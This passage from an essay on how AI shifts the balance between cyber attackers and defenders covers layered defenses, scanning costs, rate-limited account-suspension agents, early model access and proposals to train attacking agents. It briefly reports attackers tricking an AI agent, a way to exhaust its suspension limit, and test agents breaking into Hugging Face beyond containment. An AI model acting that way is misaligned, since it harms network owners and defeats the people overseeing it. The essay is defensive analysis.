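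The earlier example with 15 layers shows how large this effect can be. The defender notices 5% of failures, and noticing one ends the attack. An attacker who keeps their progress and has a 5% chance of breaking a layer on each try gets through all 15 in about 1 in 22,000 attacks. If the chance per try rises to 50%, the attacker gets through 48% of the time. To bring the odds back to 1 in 22,000 without adding layers, the defender would have to notice 95% of failures.

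Better AI might help defenders notice an attacker's failures, but a skilled attacker leaves fewer of them and can make them look more like ordinary activity. Lohn expects AI at the expert level to use stealthy tactics as well as the best people can. At the reliable and independent level, an agent could also work inside a network with no outside connection, where it can't ask its operators for instructions.

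Attackers' AI errors probably protect some well-watched targets today. Those targets would lose that protection at about the time their own AI became trustworthy, so the later stage of the prediction isn't simply the reverse of the first.

### Who can afford reliable AI?

Withers expects the rising cost of running the best AI to favor attackers. This cost is a new problem for defenders, because older automated security tools need little computing power.

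Suppose a company runs 2,000 programs and a thorough search of each costs $20,000, about the price of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Searching them all once would cost $40 million, while an attacker could search one program for $20,000. If the makers of 1,900 of those programs do their own searches, the company has to pay for only the remaining 100, or $2 million. The cost objection is therefore strongest for software that a company wrote itself. Falling prices also help, although they reduce attackers' costs by the same proportion.

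Murphy and Stone (2025) also object, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase assumes that defenders invest, and many don't. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

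If only a third of users install fixes in time, g is about a third even when every fix works, well below the half that defenders need in the extended model. The survey may somewhat understate the share who do, since a business with no policy may still have computers that update automatically.

These businesses have survived partly because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. If a break-in takes $3,000 of skilled work and brings in $1,000 on average, attackers will leave the business alone. But if an AI agent can do the work for $50, the business becomes a profitable target even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many such organizations to spend more only after suffering serious damage.

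Reliable AI could eventually help small organizations more than anyone else. Lohn thinks it could give them defenders they can't afford to hire now. But a business with no security staff has nobody to notice the AI's mistakes, so it may need a more reliable product than a bank does. The product's maker would have to do most of the checking.

### Reliable systems from unreliable models

Defenders can use AI before it is right every time. bulutmf proposes letting the model explore ideas freely while fixed rules control what it can do. For example, the model could suggest many explanations for an alert, but the rules would stop it from disconnecting a hundred servers.

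Suppose a company with 10,000 employees uses an AI agent to suspend stolen accounts. The agent has to name the login records it relied on, and ordinary software checks that those records exist. It can suspend at most five accounts an hour, and it can't suspend an administrator's account. Each suspension ends after half an hour unless an analyst confirms it. Even if the agent were wrong every time, employees would lose at most 60 hours of work a day in total. Without the limits, a single bad decision could lock out all 10,000 people.

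The limit also applies when an attacker tricks the agent, as the hackers in the student contest may have tricked Claude. But an attacker who knew the rule could trigger five false suspensions and then use a stolen account, which the agent could no longer suspend, so the system should alert a person when it reaches the limit. Such limits also don't help against intruders the agent misses.

AI can work more freely where a crash or a proof can confirm its results. Lohn notes that even a superintelligent AI couldn't directly break software proven secure, as long as the proof's assumptions held. Defenders could then concentrate on making sure those assumptions hold, for example that the hardware is sound.

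People who check an AI's work may become less careful as the AI improves, or lose the skill to check it, which Lohn lists among AI's weaknesses. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of its patches and a reviewer catches nine in ten, so 1% of patches are wrong when they go out. A better model makes errors in only 1%, but the reviewer has become bored and catches half. The final error rate is then 0.5%, only half what it was, even though the model makes a tenth as many errors. Planting a few faulty patches would help the company discover that the reviewer is missing more of them.

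bulutmf also argues that attackers, unlike defenders, have no controlled system in which to test and correct the AI's work. That is too strong. The PaperCut attacker sorted failures by cause and repaired the software between rounds. Attackers can build good systems around unreliable models too, but they can't limit what happens on the victim's network, and the owner can.

### Giving defenders a head start

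Early access lets defenders use a powerful new model before attackers can. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. In June, it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula helps show when giving defenders a model first is useful. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, every fix works, and each side can find 100 with its old tools, which leaves the attacker with 90 that the defender hasn't fixed. A new model lets its users find 600. If only the defender has the model, the attacker's total falls to 40. Once the attacker gets it too, the total rises to 240, the same as if both had received the model on the same day.

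If the model instead finds the same 600 flaws for everyone, a defender who has already fixed them leaves the attacker nothing new to find. Without the head start, the attacker could exploit any of the 600 until the defender fixed it. Early access therefore gives the defender a lasting benefit when both sides find overlapping sets of flaws and the defender fixes them in time.

Firefox is a good example of the second condition, since Mozilla quickly fixed the bugs that Mythos Preview found. But two months is a short time for many other products. At the 2021 average of 52 days per fix, users would have had only about a week to install it.

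A head start also depends on keeping the model away from attackers. Lohn points out that a provider can choose its customers, refuse requests and record how people use the model, but that attackers may be able to turn to a less scrupulous provider. A rival developer could also end the head start by releasing a similar model. So could theft of the model, which is one reason Withers recommends better information security at AI companies.

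Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents trained to attack. They argue that filtered training data, refusals and access controls won't stop an adversary who runs an openly available model, so defenders need to learn how such agents attack before adversaries use them. They propose tests that cover whole attacks, since existing ones leave out steps such as combining several exploits. The agents would stay in closely monitored practice networks, and developers would use the findings to train other agents that could only defend.

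Some evidence supports this. Iranmanesh and colleagues built an attacking agent that exposed many faulty patches. Such an agent can also help a maintainer decide which of a hundred flaws to fix first by showing which ones it can exploit.

However, the proposal has the same weakness that Zhuo and colleagues see in other safeguards. They warn that even restricted models can leak or be copied, and a leaked agent trained to attack would be more useful to criminals than an ordinary one. It may also be hard to train an agent that can find and demonstrate flaws but can't exploit them, because a demonstration is often the first part of an exploit. The agents would be hard to contain too, as OpenAI's test agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.
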